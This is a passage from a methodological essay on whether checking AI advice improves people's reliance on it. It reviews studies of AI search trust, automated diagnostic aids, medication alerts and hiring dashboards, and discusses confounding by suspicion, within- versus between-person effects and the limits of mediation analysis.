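In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the results of nine search queries and asked how far they trusted each one. For 785 of them, the AI's answers came with clickable references. On three of seven queries, chosen at random, a reference was broken or irrelevant. This had no significant effect on trust, clicks or time on the page (1.2 seconds more, with a standard error of 2.5). Unlike the medical experiment, this one varied the fault at random within each query, so differences between questions can't explain the result. But a broken link can raise doubt only in someone who opens it, and participants only had to rate the answers, with nothing depending on their being right. The click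 measure also counted every click on the page, including those needed to give six ratings, so a few extra clicks on sources would have been hard to detect.

### Errors that people find while checking

Research on automation has tested this differently, using people trained in how to check. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The students could check it against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but had to click to see each one. The researchers measured the share of the necessary readings that each student opened. They had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it.

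In the first experiment, 42 students used an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't especially hard, since 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid identified it. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. Students who accepted it and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened.

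Students who caught the aid's error and students who missed it had spent the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, and the others kept their usual pace.

If the researchers had measured only time, they would have found that students who checked for longer were better at catching the error. But because the two groups had worked at the same pace before, the extra time was probably a reaction to readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. The data don't rule out the reverse, that some students happened to look longer this time and so noticed the contradiction. The time spent on each reading in sequence would help settle this. If students slowed down only after the first contradictory reading, they were reacting to it.

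The error affected students' clicks much less than the time they spent. They were already opening 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, so clicks had little room to increase.

Kovach and colleagues found a similar contrast between usual pace and time after the advice. The time people took over their first judgment did not by itself predict whether they would revise it. Only the time they took after the recommendation did, and that includes time spent on the decision itself. The spacecraft experiment has the advantage that time per reading excludes some of this decision time. It probably doesn't exclude all of it, because a student can think about the diagnosis with a reading open.

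### The effect of an earlier failure

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether students check more after seeing the aid fail. Half of the students, chosen at random, received a wrong diagnosis at the first fault. All the students then received either five or 20 right diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report on the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation*, so the two publications count as one experiment.

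Of the two groups that received 20 right diagnoses, the one that had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings for them, and the other opened 92.0%. No reading contradicted these diagnoses, so the students can't have been reacting to something they found. The early failure must have changed their approach beforehand, either by making them suspicious or by teaching them that checks can catch errors. This is better evidence that prior doubt affects checking than a comparison of wrong and right answers could provide. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept or correct a diagnosis, so a study that measured only time would have missed the effect.

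The students trusted the aid less after its early failure, then slowly regained trust as it kept giving correct diagnoses. Their checking did not fall back as their trust recovered, possibly because they had begun checking out of suspicion and it had become routine.

The early failure also seems to have reduced errors. When the aid gave its final wrong diagnosis, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Manzey and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives p = 0.049, and one more error in the early-failure group would raise it well above the usual threshold. It's also unclear whether the extra checks were responsible. The share of readings opened rose by only five points, while errors fell from 20% to 5%, and the early failure may have made students pay more attention to the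 readings they would have opened anyway.

The students' answers to questions asked immediately after the final diagnosis suggest that attention mattered. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

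Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The recall test came after the decision, so some students may have inferred a normal flow from the diagnosis they had just accepted. If the effect is real, a log can show a complete check even when the person learned nothing from it. Such checks make the benefit of opening sources look small, even if people who read them attentively gain a lot.

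Without random assignment, the effect of an earlier error is easy to overstate. Kovach and colleagues looked at what happened after an apparent AI mistake, when the AI contradicted a participant's near-certain belief and the participant barely changed it. On the next photograph, participants revised their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the round, and the current recommendation and belief, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. Most of the raw difference arose because people who hold firm once tend to revise rarely in general.

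### Doubt that shortens checking

In Li and Aral's data, doubt doesn't always go with more effort. Among participants who saw AI answers, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 1.14 fewer seconds on the page, which is consistent with suspicion making people look more closely. But more trusting participants also clicked more, by 0.11 clicks per point. Both links are very weak, with trust explaining about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

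The researchers also changed the page at random, which affected both trust and effort:

| Change to the page | Trust (points) | Time (seconds) | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickable references, compared with a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| Highlighting of certain and uncertain passages, compared with a plain AI answer* | −0.16 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| Highlighting of uncertain passages only, compared with highlighting of both kinds | −0.34 | −2.7 | +0.06 (not significant) |

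*Includes answers with only the uncertain passages highlighted.

Time and trust moved in the same direction in every row, although the correlation between them was negative. The treatments also changed things other than trust. References give people something to open, and highlighting saves them from having to find the doubtful passages. But the last row compares two kinds of highlighting, and the version that raised more doubt led people to spend less time. A reader who sees that a passage is uncertain can lower their rating and go on to the next page.

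The step scores used by Villavicencio and colleagues may have had a similar effect. People who saw them searched less than people who saw no uncertainty information, but they did not agree with the AI significantly more often. The researchers suggest that participants used the scores as an internal check in place of an external one.

Suspicion can therefore distort the links between checking and reliance in either direction. If people reject doubtful answers at once and check the ones they are inclined to accept, rejection will be more common on unchecked trials. Checking will then appear to lower RSR and raise RAIR, even if it has no effect on either. This is most likely when people lose nothing by rejecting an answer. People who need a correct answer to replace the AI's have more reason to keep looking.

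### Checking as a habit

Suspicion would distort the results less if most checking were habitual. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent chatbot users check out of routine, which is compatible with trust. Pyae surveyed 153 people, most of them students, and found no detectable correlation between how far they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and how far they agreed that they double-check its information before acting on it (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About two-thirds said that they double-check. Asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% chose numbers and 36.6% chose creative ideas. A person can follow a rule such as "always check numbers" without doubting any particular number.

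The survey can't show how much checking is habitual, because it compares people by their general attitudes. Someone who generally trusts chatbots may still check the one answer in ten that looks wrong, and someone who distrusts them may not bother to check at all. If both kinds of people are common, trust and checking will be uncorrelated across people, even if suspicion determines which answers each person checks.

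The finding of no correlation is also somewhat uncertain. When Pyae removed five respondents who gave the same rating to every item, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). The survey measured trust and checking with only one question each, which Pyae acknowledges tends to weaken correlations. In their own words, respondents tended to connect doubt with specific kinds of failure, such as mathematical errors, which suggests that the answer itself prompts some of their checks.

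Even so, habit could explain much of the checking in these experiments. The students in the spacecraft simulation opened most of the necessary readings when nothing was wrong. One participant in the medical experiment reported verifying every AI answer independently. In the group with step scores, people searched on 15.7% of trials with right answers, nearly half their rate for wrong ones. If they would have searched on the wrong-answer trials at that same rate had the answers been right, the errors account for slightly more than half of their searches on those trials. In the group without uncertainty information, errors may account for few searches or none. But not all searches on right answers can be attributed to habit, because people sometimes suspect right answers too.

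The share of checking that comes from habit probably depends on the kind of error. People who know the subject can suspect an answer that conflicts with their knowledge, and a low confidence score can make anyone suspicious. Without such a score, people have no similar reason to suspect a fluent error on an unfamiliar subject, so they will mostly catch it only if they check that kind of answer anyway. Reverse causation from prior suspicion should therefore be a smaller problem in studies that use such errors and show no confidence scores than in studies with obvious mistakes. Even in those studies, people may check further because they find a contradiction during a check, and people who habitually check may also differ in skill.

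## Comparing trials and comparing people

If habitual checkers are also more skilled, comparing them with people who rarely check can give a different result from comparing one person's long checks with the same person's short ones. The first comparison estimates a between-person effect, and the second estimates a within-person effect. The between-person effect is useful to a hospital deciding whose AI-assisted work needs a second look, because it shows whether people who check little make more mistakes, whatever the reason. A designer deciding whether to add a "check this answer" button needs to know whether the same person would make fewer mistakes by checking more. The within-person effect comes closer to measuring this, although suspicion can distort it too.

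The two effects can have opposite signs. *To center or not to center?* gives the example of typing. A person probably makes more typos when typing faster than usual, but people who type fast on average probably make fewer typos, because they have more practice.

### Experts and novices

Suppose half the participants in a study are experts, who check for one minute on average and have an RSR of 80%. The other half are novices, who check for three minutes on average and have an RSR of 40%. Each person checks for half a minute less than their own average on half of the trials and half a minute more on the other half. Within each person, an extra minute of checking is associated with an RSR 10 percentage points higher.

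| | Shorter checks | Longer checks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.5 minutes, 75% | 1.5 minutes, 85% | 1 minute, 80% |
| Novices | 2.5 minutes, 35% | 3.5 minutes, 45% | 3 minutes, 40% |

The between-person slope is (40 − 80) ÷ (3 − 1) = −20 points a minute, while the within-person slope is (85 − 75) ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = +10 points a minute. A researcher who correlated each participant's average time with their RSR would conclude that people who check more reject fewer errors. A researcher who pooled all the trials would find a slope of −14 points a minute, because 80% of the variation in checking time is between experts and novices.

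All of these slopes describe the data correctly, but the designer could learn about the button only from the within-person slope. The novices may check for longer because they know less, so their long checks may not cause their low RSR.

### A model with two coefficients

A researcher can estimate both slopes at once by splitting effort into a person's average and each trial's deviation from it. For RSR, the researcher keeps only the trials that count towards it, and records success as 1 if the person kept the right answer and 0 otherwise:

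Success = constant + *W* × (effort − person's average effort) + *B* × person's average effort + person effect + question effect + error

*W*, the within-person slope, is 0.10 per minute here, and *B*, the between-person slope, is −0.20 per minute. The person effect allows some people to do better than their average effort would predict. The same model applies to RAIR, using the trials that count towards that ratio. Researchers often use a logistic version, which keeps predicted success rates between 0 and 1.

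The question effect matters because a question's difficulty can influence both effort and success. In the spacecraft simulation, Manzey and colleagues found that students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones. A researcher whose model has no question effect could attribute errors to incomplete checks when they came from harder questions.

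Many researchers use a simpler model with one coefficient for effort and a random intercept, which is a person effect that the model treats as a random draw. This may look like enough to deal with differences between people, since everyone gets their own baseline. But the model assumes that the baselines are unrelated to effort, and in the example they are closely related, since experts have high baselines and check briefly. The single coefficient then blends the two slopes. With the same number of trials for each person, and leaving question effects aside, the blend is:

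Single coefficient = (*v* × *W* + *k* × *u* × *B*) ÷ (*v* + *k* × *u*)

Here *v* is the variance of effort within people (0.25 in the example) and *u* is the variance of people's average effort (1 in the example). The weight *k* is error variance / (error variance + trials per person × variance of the person effects), so it shrinks as each person completes more trials.

In a large sample of these experts and novices, the single coefficient would be about −14 points a minute with four qualifying trials per person, close to zero with 36, and about +7 with 100, even though the participants behave identically in each case. Since studies of AI advice often have only a few qualifying trials per person, a model with only a random intercept will often give an estimate that mostly reflects differences between people.

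*Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* compares the single-coefficient model with four alternatives, including the split above. One alternative leaves effort uncentered and adds the person's average as a second predictor. The coefficient on the average is then *B* − *W*, or −30 points a minute in the example. It compares people on checks of equal length. If both slopes continued in a straight line, an expert would have an RSR of 90% on a two-minute check and a novice would have 30%, a gap of 60 points for a two-minute difference in averages. *Multilevel analyses of on-demand medication data* describes adding the averages as a way to test whether the within-person and between-person effects differ.

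Another alternative, the fixed-effects model, compares each person only with themselves and estimates no between-person slope. People who put the same effort into every trial contribute nothing to its estimate of *W*. If the outcome is binary, the usual conditional logistic version also excludes people who always succeed or always fail, which can remove much of the sample when each person completes only three or four trials.

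Differences between questions can distort the estimated effect of effort, just as differences between people can. If some questions take longer to check and are also harder, a random question effect won't fully separate difficulty from effort. The researcher can give each question its own fixed effect, or split effort into an average and deviations from it by question as well as by person.

### Time on task in educational tests

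Researchers in educational testing have long faced a similar problem with the time people spend on a question. A person is usually more accurate when they slow down, but skilled people often work faster. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) point out in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* that the link between time and accuracy can therefore be negative across a population even when it is positive within every person.

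Goldhammer and colleagues analysed answers from 1,020 adults in Germany to computer-based reading and problem-solving tasks. Spending more time was associated with fewer correct answers in reading (a coefficient of −0.61 on the log-odds scale) and more correct answers in problem solving (+0.56). The association also varied with the person and the task together. The coefficient was −1.90 for a proficient reader on an easy reading task and +0.55 for a poor reader on a difficult one. They suggest that skilled people solve easy tasks by routine, so taking a long time is a sign of trouble, while careful work helps on hard tasks.

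They acknowledge that a single time coefficient is hard to interpret, because time on a task depends on both how long the task takes and how fast the person works. They therefore let the coefficient vary between tasks and between people. Within one task, differences in time come from the people who did it, and within one person they come from the tasks. This helps, but it doesn't separate each person's average time from their deviations from that average, so the average coefficients can still mix effects between people with effects within a person.

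If checking AI advice works similarly, two studies could find opposite links between effort and RSR because one used harder questions or less skilled participants. Checking could still have the same effect for a given person on a given question in both studies.

Total time can also hide associations that run in opposite directions. In one task, 182 people looked through search results for five job websites and were asked to bookmark the two that required neither registration nor a fee. Total time did not significantly predict success. More time on the two qualifying pages was associated with success (+0.96), more time on the list of search results was associated with failure (−1.78), and time on the other pages had no significant association with either. A study of checking could similarly separate time on sources that bear on the AI's answer from time spent elsewhere.

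Even this more detailed result has a reverse-causation problem. People who recognised a qualifying page had to bookmark it, and bookmarking may have added time on that page. Goldhammer and colleagues make no causal claim, and note that motivation could affect both time and success.

### Differences that remain in each comparison

Comparing a person's trials with each other controls for traits that stay constant, such as expertise, reading speed and a general distrust of AI, but not for suspicion that varies from one answer to the next. In the earlier example, checking had no effect but was associated with a 29-point gap in RSR. Those trials all came from one person, so a within-person analysis would reproduce the whole gap. Suspicion could also explain the 10 points a minute among experts and novices.

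A person also knows more about some topics than others. A nurse may suspect a wrong answer about drugs, check it and reject it, but notice nothing odd about a wrong answer on tax law. Question effects adjust for each question's average difficulty across participants, but not for the drug question being easier for the nurse than for an accountant.

When people are compared, averaging each person's checking over many trials smooths out much of the momentary suspicion, but the average still varies with skill, diligence and general distrust. General distrust can distort how checking correlates with RSR and RAIR across people, just as momentary suspicion does across trials.

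A questionnaire on people's general willingness to trust may not solve this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found this trait did not predict reliance on AI. It instead relates the trust people report at the start of an interaction to their reliance in that interaction. It hypothesizes that people accept more wrong advice when their trust is high and reject more right advice when it is low. Trust measured this way can change from trial to trial, so a researcher could split it, like effort, into each person's average and the deviations from that average.

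People's average effort also depends partly on how many errors they notice. Suppose two people usually check for 20 seconds, and each spends another 60 seconds whenever they notice an error. If the AI is wrong on 40% of trials, the person who notices 80% of its errors averages about 39 seconds per trial, and the person who notices 20% averages about 25. The more observant person will probably have the higher RSR and appear to be the more diligent checker, although both spend the same 20 seconds checking when they don't notice an error.

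### Effort on trials where the AI is right

A researcher can remove this distortion by averaging each person's effort only over trials where the AI was right, then using that average to predict RSR on trials where the AI was wrong. Both people in the example would then score 20 seconds, because finding an error or deciding to reject it can't add to the effort measured on other trials.

The best trials for this purpose are probably those on which the initial answer and the AI's answer were both right. If the initial answer was wrong, it conflicted with the AI's right one, so less knowledgeable people would record more effort simply because they met more disagreement. Trials on which both answers were right don't count towards RSR or RAIR, so the same measure of effort can predict either.

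In the spacecraft simulation, students who caught the aid's error had worked at the same pace beforehand as those who missed it, which suggests that a student's usual pace of checking did not matter much. But each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the evidence is weak.

This remedy can't separate effort from skill. The experts and novices would show the same negative slope if their average times were the same on trials where the advice was right. People may also check differently when they agree with the AI, so their effort on those trials may be a poor guide to how they check when they disagree. And if each person has only a few trials that count towards RSR, noise can still hide a real link.

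### Effort and suspicion before the evidence appears

A researcher can also count only the effort a person makes before they could have seen a contradiction, such as whether they opened any source or how long they read before reaching the passage that contradicts the AI. Later effort may only reflect the time it takes to reject the advice. *Automated decision aids* reports an example from simulated air traffic control, where people had to detect conflicts between aircraft. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched trials without an aid.

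Early effort can still result from prior suspicion, and restricting the measure to early effort discards later effort that may be useful. For example, if the contradiction appears only in the third document, a person who stops after two will miss it, but a measure that counts only whether people opened a source gives that person the same score as someone who read all three.

To control for prior suspicion, a researcher could ask people to rate it before they can open any source, then compare checked and unchecked trials with the same rating. This would control only for the suspicion that the rating captures.

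The rating would have to be very accurate. In the example with the 29-point gap, suppose each person reports whether they are suspicious, and the report is correct 80% of the time, both when they check and when they don't. When people report suspicion, RSR would be 71% after a check and 45% without one. When they report no suspicion, it would be 45% after a check and 27% without one. Adjusting for the reports would leave gaps of 26 and 18 points, even though checking has no effect in this example.

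Asking for a rating before every check may also change behavior. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. The rating is such a prompt, so it could make participants more suspicious than ordinary users. A researcher could ask for it on a random half of trials to see whether it changes how much people check. Even a perfectly accurate rating would miss suspicion that arises during the check.

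### Carry-over between trials

A person's earlier trials also affect their later ones. Someone who catches an error may trust the AI less and check its next answers more carefully, as the students did after the randomised early failure in the spacecraft simulation. Most online studies don't tell participants after each trial whether the AI was right, so the people who become warier will mostly be those who caught an error themselves. Differences between observant and unobservant people can therefore grow over a session in these studies.

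This can mislead a within-person analysis too. Suppose a person checks for 30 seconds on each of the first five trials, catches an error on the fifth, and then checks for 60 seconds on each of the remaining five. Their average is 45 seconds, so the trial on which they caught the error counts as 15 seconds below average. If enough people behave like this, catching errors will be associated with low effort, even though nobody checked less on that trial than on earlier ones. This happens because each person's average includes trials that came after they caught the error.

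Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for the number of errors a person has caught so far, the time since the last one and the trial number. The trial number is necessary because people change with practice. Students in the spacecraft simulation gradually opened fewer readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, while the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Researchers can also analyse only the trials before a person first catches an error.

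A model that includes only the previous trial will often be too simple. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 right diagnoses were needed to make up for the trust lost through one early failure. The effect of a failure can also be specific to one kind of error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people work with a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures later relied less blindly on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they did not check diagnoses more carefully or accept fewer wrong ones. A simple count of past errors would not distinguish missing alarms from wrong diagnoses.

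No record of past trials can include every change in trust. A person may lose trust after wrongly believing the AI made a mistake, or after noticing an error but accepting the answer anyway. Controlling for past trials also doesn't account for a person's suspicion of the current answer.

### Medical students and a drug reference

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) draws a causal conclusion about checking from observed differences in effort. It uses logs from an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed medicines for simulated patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient.

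The prescribing software either flagged the dangerous medicine, flagged a safe one instead, or gave no alerts. The lists had either three or eight medicines, so there were six conditions, and each student completed one scenario in each. The 2019 analysis leaves out three further conditions with interruptions. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference. The researchers told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double check.

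The students gave no initial answers, so the experiment can't provide RSR or RAIR. It measured two kinds of error instead: prescribing the dangerous medicine and leaving out a safe one because of a false alarm.

When the software missed the danger, students who had not looked up the dangerous medicine were more likely to prescribe it (p = 0.002 for short lists and 0.001 for long ones). When the software gave a false alarm about a medicine, students who had not looked it up were more likely to leave it out. Looking it up correlated with this error at −0.38 for short lists and −0.41 for long ones, but 45.9% of those who looked it up still left it out.

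Each of these tests compares different students, because a student completed only one scenario in each condition. The tests therefore do not control for stable differences between students. A student who knows more about medicines may be better both at choosing what to look up and at avoiding errors. Students in the same condition also saw different scenarios, because the researchers randomly assigned scenarios to conditions for each student. Some scenarios contained a more obvious danger, which may have led more students both to look up the right medicine and to reject it.

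Suspicion is a particular concern because the researchers recorded whether students looked up the one medicine that mattered. A student who picks it out from a list of eight may already suspect it, whereas a student with a list of three can easily look up everything routinely. Without alerts, the link between looking up the dangerous medicine and avoiding it was significant for long lists (p < 0.001) but not for short ones (p = 0.21), as we would expect if suspicion prompted the lookups. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not test whether the two links differed, and the link was significant for both list lengths when the software missed the danger.

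Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera also fitted a multilevel model, but it used errors to predict viewing time. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine had spent 24.7% of their task time viewing references, compared with 28.4% for those who avoided it (p = 0.035). When there was a false alarm, students who wrongly left out the safe medicine had spent 23.6%, compared with 29.7% for the others (p = 0.018). We can't tell from this model how much an extra minute of reading reduces errors. The same results could also arise if students read for longer because they had found a danger or a false alarm.

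The model had a random intercept for each student but did not split errors into each student's average and deviations from it. Its estimates therefore mix comparisons between students who made more or fewer errors with comparisons between the same student's scenarios with and without an error. The researchers report that 23% of the variance in viewing time lay between students. The rest, which includes random noise, lay between scenarios completed by the same student, so viewing time was not mainly a fixed habit. But we can't tell from the 23% how much of the link between viewing time and errors came from differences between students.

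The evidence from this model is also fairly weak in other ways. The model includes only 366 of the 720 scenarios, because students opened no reference in 254 and another 100 lacked usable times. The researchers also chose the predictors by comparing 13 models, which tends to make the p-values for the chosen predictors too small.

The researchers nevertheless consider it "very likely that this relationship is causal", with less checking making it harder to discover errors. Checking probably did help some students, because the reference contained the information needed to identify each danger and more than half of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. But the size of the link is a poor guide to how much checking helped.

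A comparison between conditions gives the researchers some further support. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software missed the danger than when it gave no alerts. More students also prescribed it, 79% compared with 46% for short lists and 75% compared with 48% for long ones. The same students completed both conditions, with scenarios assigned at random, so differences in skill can't explain this. However, the absence of an alert may have convinced students that the medicine was safe and so caused errors even among those who looked it up.

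Checking was also linked to errors on long lists without alerts, where students couldn't have checked more out of distrust of the software because it gave no advice. Distrust of the software therefore can't be the whole explanation for the link. But knowledge of medicines, suspicion of a particular medicine and general diligence could all produce the link without alerts, and presumably they also operate when the alerts are wrong. Finding the link in both conditions therefore doesn't make a causal interpretation much stronger. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera say that little is known about what prompts clinicians to verify, and they advise clinicians to verify whenever they suspect a safety problem. If the students already did this, suspicion would explain at least part of the link.

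The same data would allow a within-person comparison, testing whether students made fewer errors in the scenarios where they looked up the relevant medicine. Thirty-four students opened at least one reference in every scenario and 11 never opened any, so the other 75 opened references in some scenarios but not others. But each student had only two scenarios with wrong alerts, or three including the one with an interruption, so few would have varied in both checking and errors. A researcher could also use how much each student checked without alerts to predict their errors when the alerts were wrong. That would prevent a discovery in one scenario from inflating the measure of effort, but more knowledgeable students might still do better for reasons other than checking.

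## What mediation analysis can and cannot show about checking

Random assignment removes the differences in knowledge and diligence that weaken the evidence from the medical students. A researcher can warn a random half of participants that the AI makes mistakes, then compare how much the two groups check and how often they reject wrong advice. If the warned group does more of both, the warning may have improved reliance by making people check. Mediation analysis is the standard way to test this. It treats checking as the mediator and divides the warning's effect into an indirect effect, which runs through checking, and a direct effect, which covers every other route.

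### Two regressions and a product

The usual method, which the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, relies on two regressions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, write them as:

Mᵢ = α₂ + β₂Tᵢ + εᵢ₂

Yᵢ = α₃ + β₃Tᵢ + γMᵢ + εᵢ₃

For each person *i*, T is 1 with the warning and 0 without it, M is checking effort, and Y is the outcome, such as the person's RSR. β₂ is the warning's effect on checking, γ is the effect of checking on the outcome, and β₃ is the warning's direct effect. The α terms are constants, and the errors, ε, contain everything else that affects checking or the outcome. Then:

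Indirect effect = β₂ × γ

Total effect = β₃ + β₂ × γ

If the warning adds two minutes of checking and each minute raises RSR by three percentage points, the indirect effect is six points. If the warning raises RSR by ten points in total, the direct effect is the other four.

Because the researcher assigns the warning at random, comparing the two groups gives unbiased estimates of β₂ and of the total effect. It does not give γ, because the people in each group chose how much to check. The estimate of γ comes from comparing people who checked more with people who checked less within the same group, and suspicion can distort this comparison as much as in a study without a warning. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) say in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that measuring a mediator this way "breaks" the experiment, because it brings in data that the researcher did not randomise.

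A researcher can run the analysis once for RSR and once for RAIR. The warning should come after the initial answer, because an earlier warning could change which trials count towards each ratio.

### What the product assumes

Imai and colleagues define the indirect effect for one person as:

Yᵢ(t, Mᵢ(1)) − Yᵢ(t, Mᵢ(0))

Mᵢ(1) is how much the person would check with the warning, and Mᵢ(0) is how much they would check without it. Yᵢ(t, m) is the outcome if the warning is present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0) and the amount of checking is m. The formula keeps the warning fixed and changes only the checking. Nobody can observe both terms, because one of them describes a person who sees the warning but checks as much as they would without it, or who doesn't see the warning but checks as much as they would with it.

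To estimate the average of this effect, researchers need an assumption called sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

{Yᵢ(t′, m), Mᵢ(t)} ⊥ Tᵢ | Xᵢ = x

Yᵢ(t′, m) ⊥ Mᵢ(t) | Tᵢ = t, Xᵢ = x

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", the bar means "among people with", and X stands for characteristics measured before the warning. The upper line requires that who gets the warning is unrelated to how people would check and how well they would do, which random assignment guarantees. The lower line requires that, among people in the same group with the same characteristics, how much each person checks is unrelated to how well they would do at any given level of checking. This would hold if the researcher had also assigned the amount of checking at random. The experiment doesn't guarantee it, and it fails when people check because they are suspicious and would have rejected the advice anyway.

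Imai and colleagues prove that β₂ × γ is the average indirect effect if both lines hold and the two regressions are correct. They also stress that data from such an experiment contain no information about whether the lower line holds.

### A false indirect effect

Warnings are especially likely to violate the lower line, because they probably work partly by making people suspicious. Suppose a warning raises suspicion, and suspicion increases both checking and the rejection of wrong advice, but checking itself has no effect. Measure checking and rejection on scales that give each error a variance of 1. The warning raises both by 0.5. People in the same group still differ in how suspicious they are, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.4. The regression then gives:

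Estimated γ = true γ + correlation of the errors × (SD of ε₃ ÷ SD of ε₂) = 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the estimated direct effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A researcher would report that checking accounts for 40% of the warning's effect, when it accounts for none. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The same calculation can produce a false indirect effect even if the warning doesn't change the outcome. With a total effect of zero, it would give an indirect effect of 0.2 and a direct effect of −0.2. The researcher might conclude that the warning helped people by making them check and harmed them in some other way. Real effects can cancel like this, and Imai and colleagues cite that possibility as a reason not to require a total effect before looking for an indirect one, but without that requirement a study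 can appear to show a benefit of checking when there was none.

### Why measuring suspicion is not enough

Asking people how suspicious they are and adding their ratings to the outcome regression does not generally recover the indirect effect. The lower line of the assumption allows adjustment only for characteristics that the warning could not have changed, and the warning could have changed suspicion. In this example, the researcher would still correctly find that checking has no effect if the ratings were accurate and nothing else linked checking to rejection.

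The indirect effect depends on which people the warning made suspicious. Suppose 40% of people would be suspicious without the warning and 60% with it. Suspicious people check 80% of the time and others 20%. Among warned people who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, the suspicious ones keep their answer 90% of the time if they check and 50% if they don't. The others only skim the source when they check, so they keep their answer 30% of the time either way.

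If everyone who would be suspicious without the warning is also suspicious with it, the warning makes 20% of people suspicious, and the indirect effect is about five percentage points. But a warning could also reassure some people, for example by making the designers seem honest. If suspicion with the warning were unrelated to suspicion without it, the warning would make 36% of people suspicious and reassure another 16%, and the indirect effect would be about nine points. Since no one takes part both with and without the warning, even perfectly accurate ratings from both groups couldn't show which case is true.

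Imai and colleagues explain that this problem can be solved by also assuming that the warning's direct effect is the same however much a person checks. They note that other researchers have called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic". It would fail if a warning made people read sources more attentively, because closer reading helps only people who open a source. The early failure in the spacecraft simulation may have had this effect, since it reduced errors much more than it increased the share of readings opened.

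### Reversing the order

When a study measures only the warning, checking and the decision, comparing model fit cannot show whether checking changes the decision or the decision changes checking. Each model has three coefficients to explain three relationships, so both fit perfectly. In the example with a false indirect effect, the reversed model, in which the warning changes the decision and the decision changes checking, also gives an indirect effect of 0.2 and a direct effect of 0.3, although checking and rejection have no effect on each other.

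The models can differ in fit if the researcher leaves out the direct effects. But the comparison then depends on whether those effects are zero and on how accurately the researcher measured each variable. If a log records checking poorly, the reversed model can fit better even when checking caused the decision.

The choice of mediator therefore has to come from theory. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The original researchers thought that the story changed general attitudes to public order, which then changed tolerance of the rally. Another psychologist could believe that opinions about the rally changed the general attitudes. The order is easier to establish for checking, because a log can show that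 it happened before the final answer, but a person may privately decide to reject the advice before checking it.

### Warnings in personnel selection

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) combined a randomised warning with logs of checking. Its 93 participants, nearly all students, used a dashboard with AI ratings to choose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by leaving the main page and opening the applicants' profiles.

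One group received basic instructions. A second was also told that errors might occur and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Members of a third were reminded that they were legally obliged to verify the ratings and were responsible for the decision. Because the second group received the error warning together with a request to check, any effect of the warning could come from doubt about the dashboard or from the request.

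People who checked more chose better. The number of detailed profile pages a participant opened correlated with their number of correct choices at 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. The warning also increased some kinds of checking. But neither set of additional instructions significantly changed the number of correct choices:

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
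|---|---|---|---|
| First job: detailed pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| First job: correct choices out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second job: detailed pages opened | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Second job: correct choices out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Kupfer and colleagues did not run a mediation analysis, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what one would have found. On the first job, warned participants opened about seven more detailed pages than those with basic instructions, and each extra page was associated with about 0.036 more correct choices. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.25 correct choices. The same calculation for the second job gives 0.14, although the warned group made slightly fewer correct choices there.

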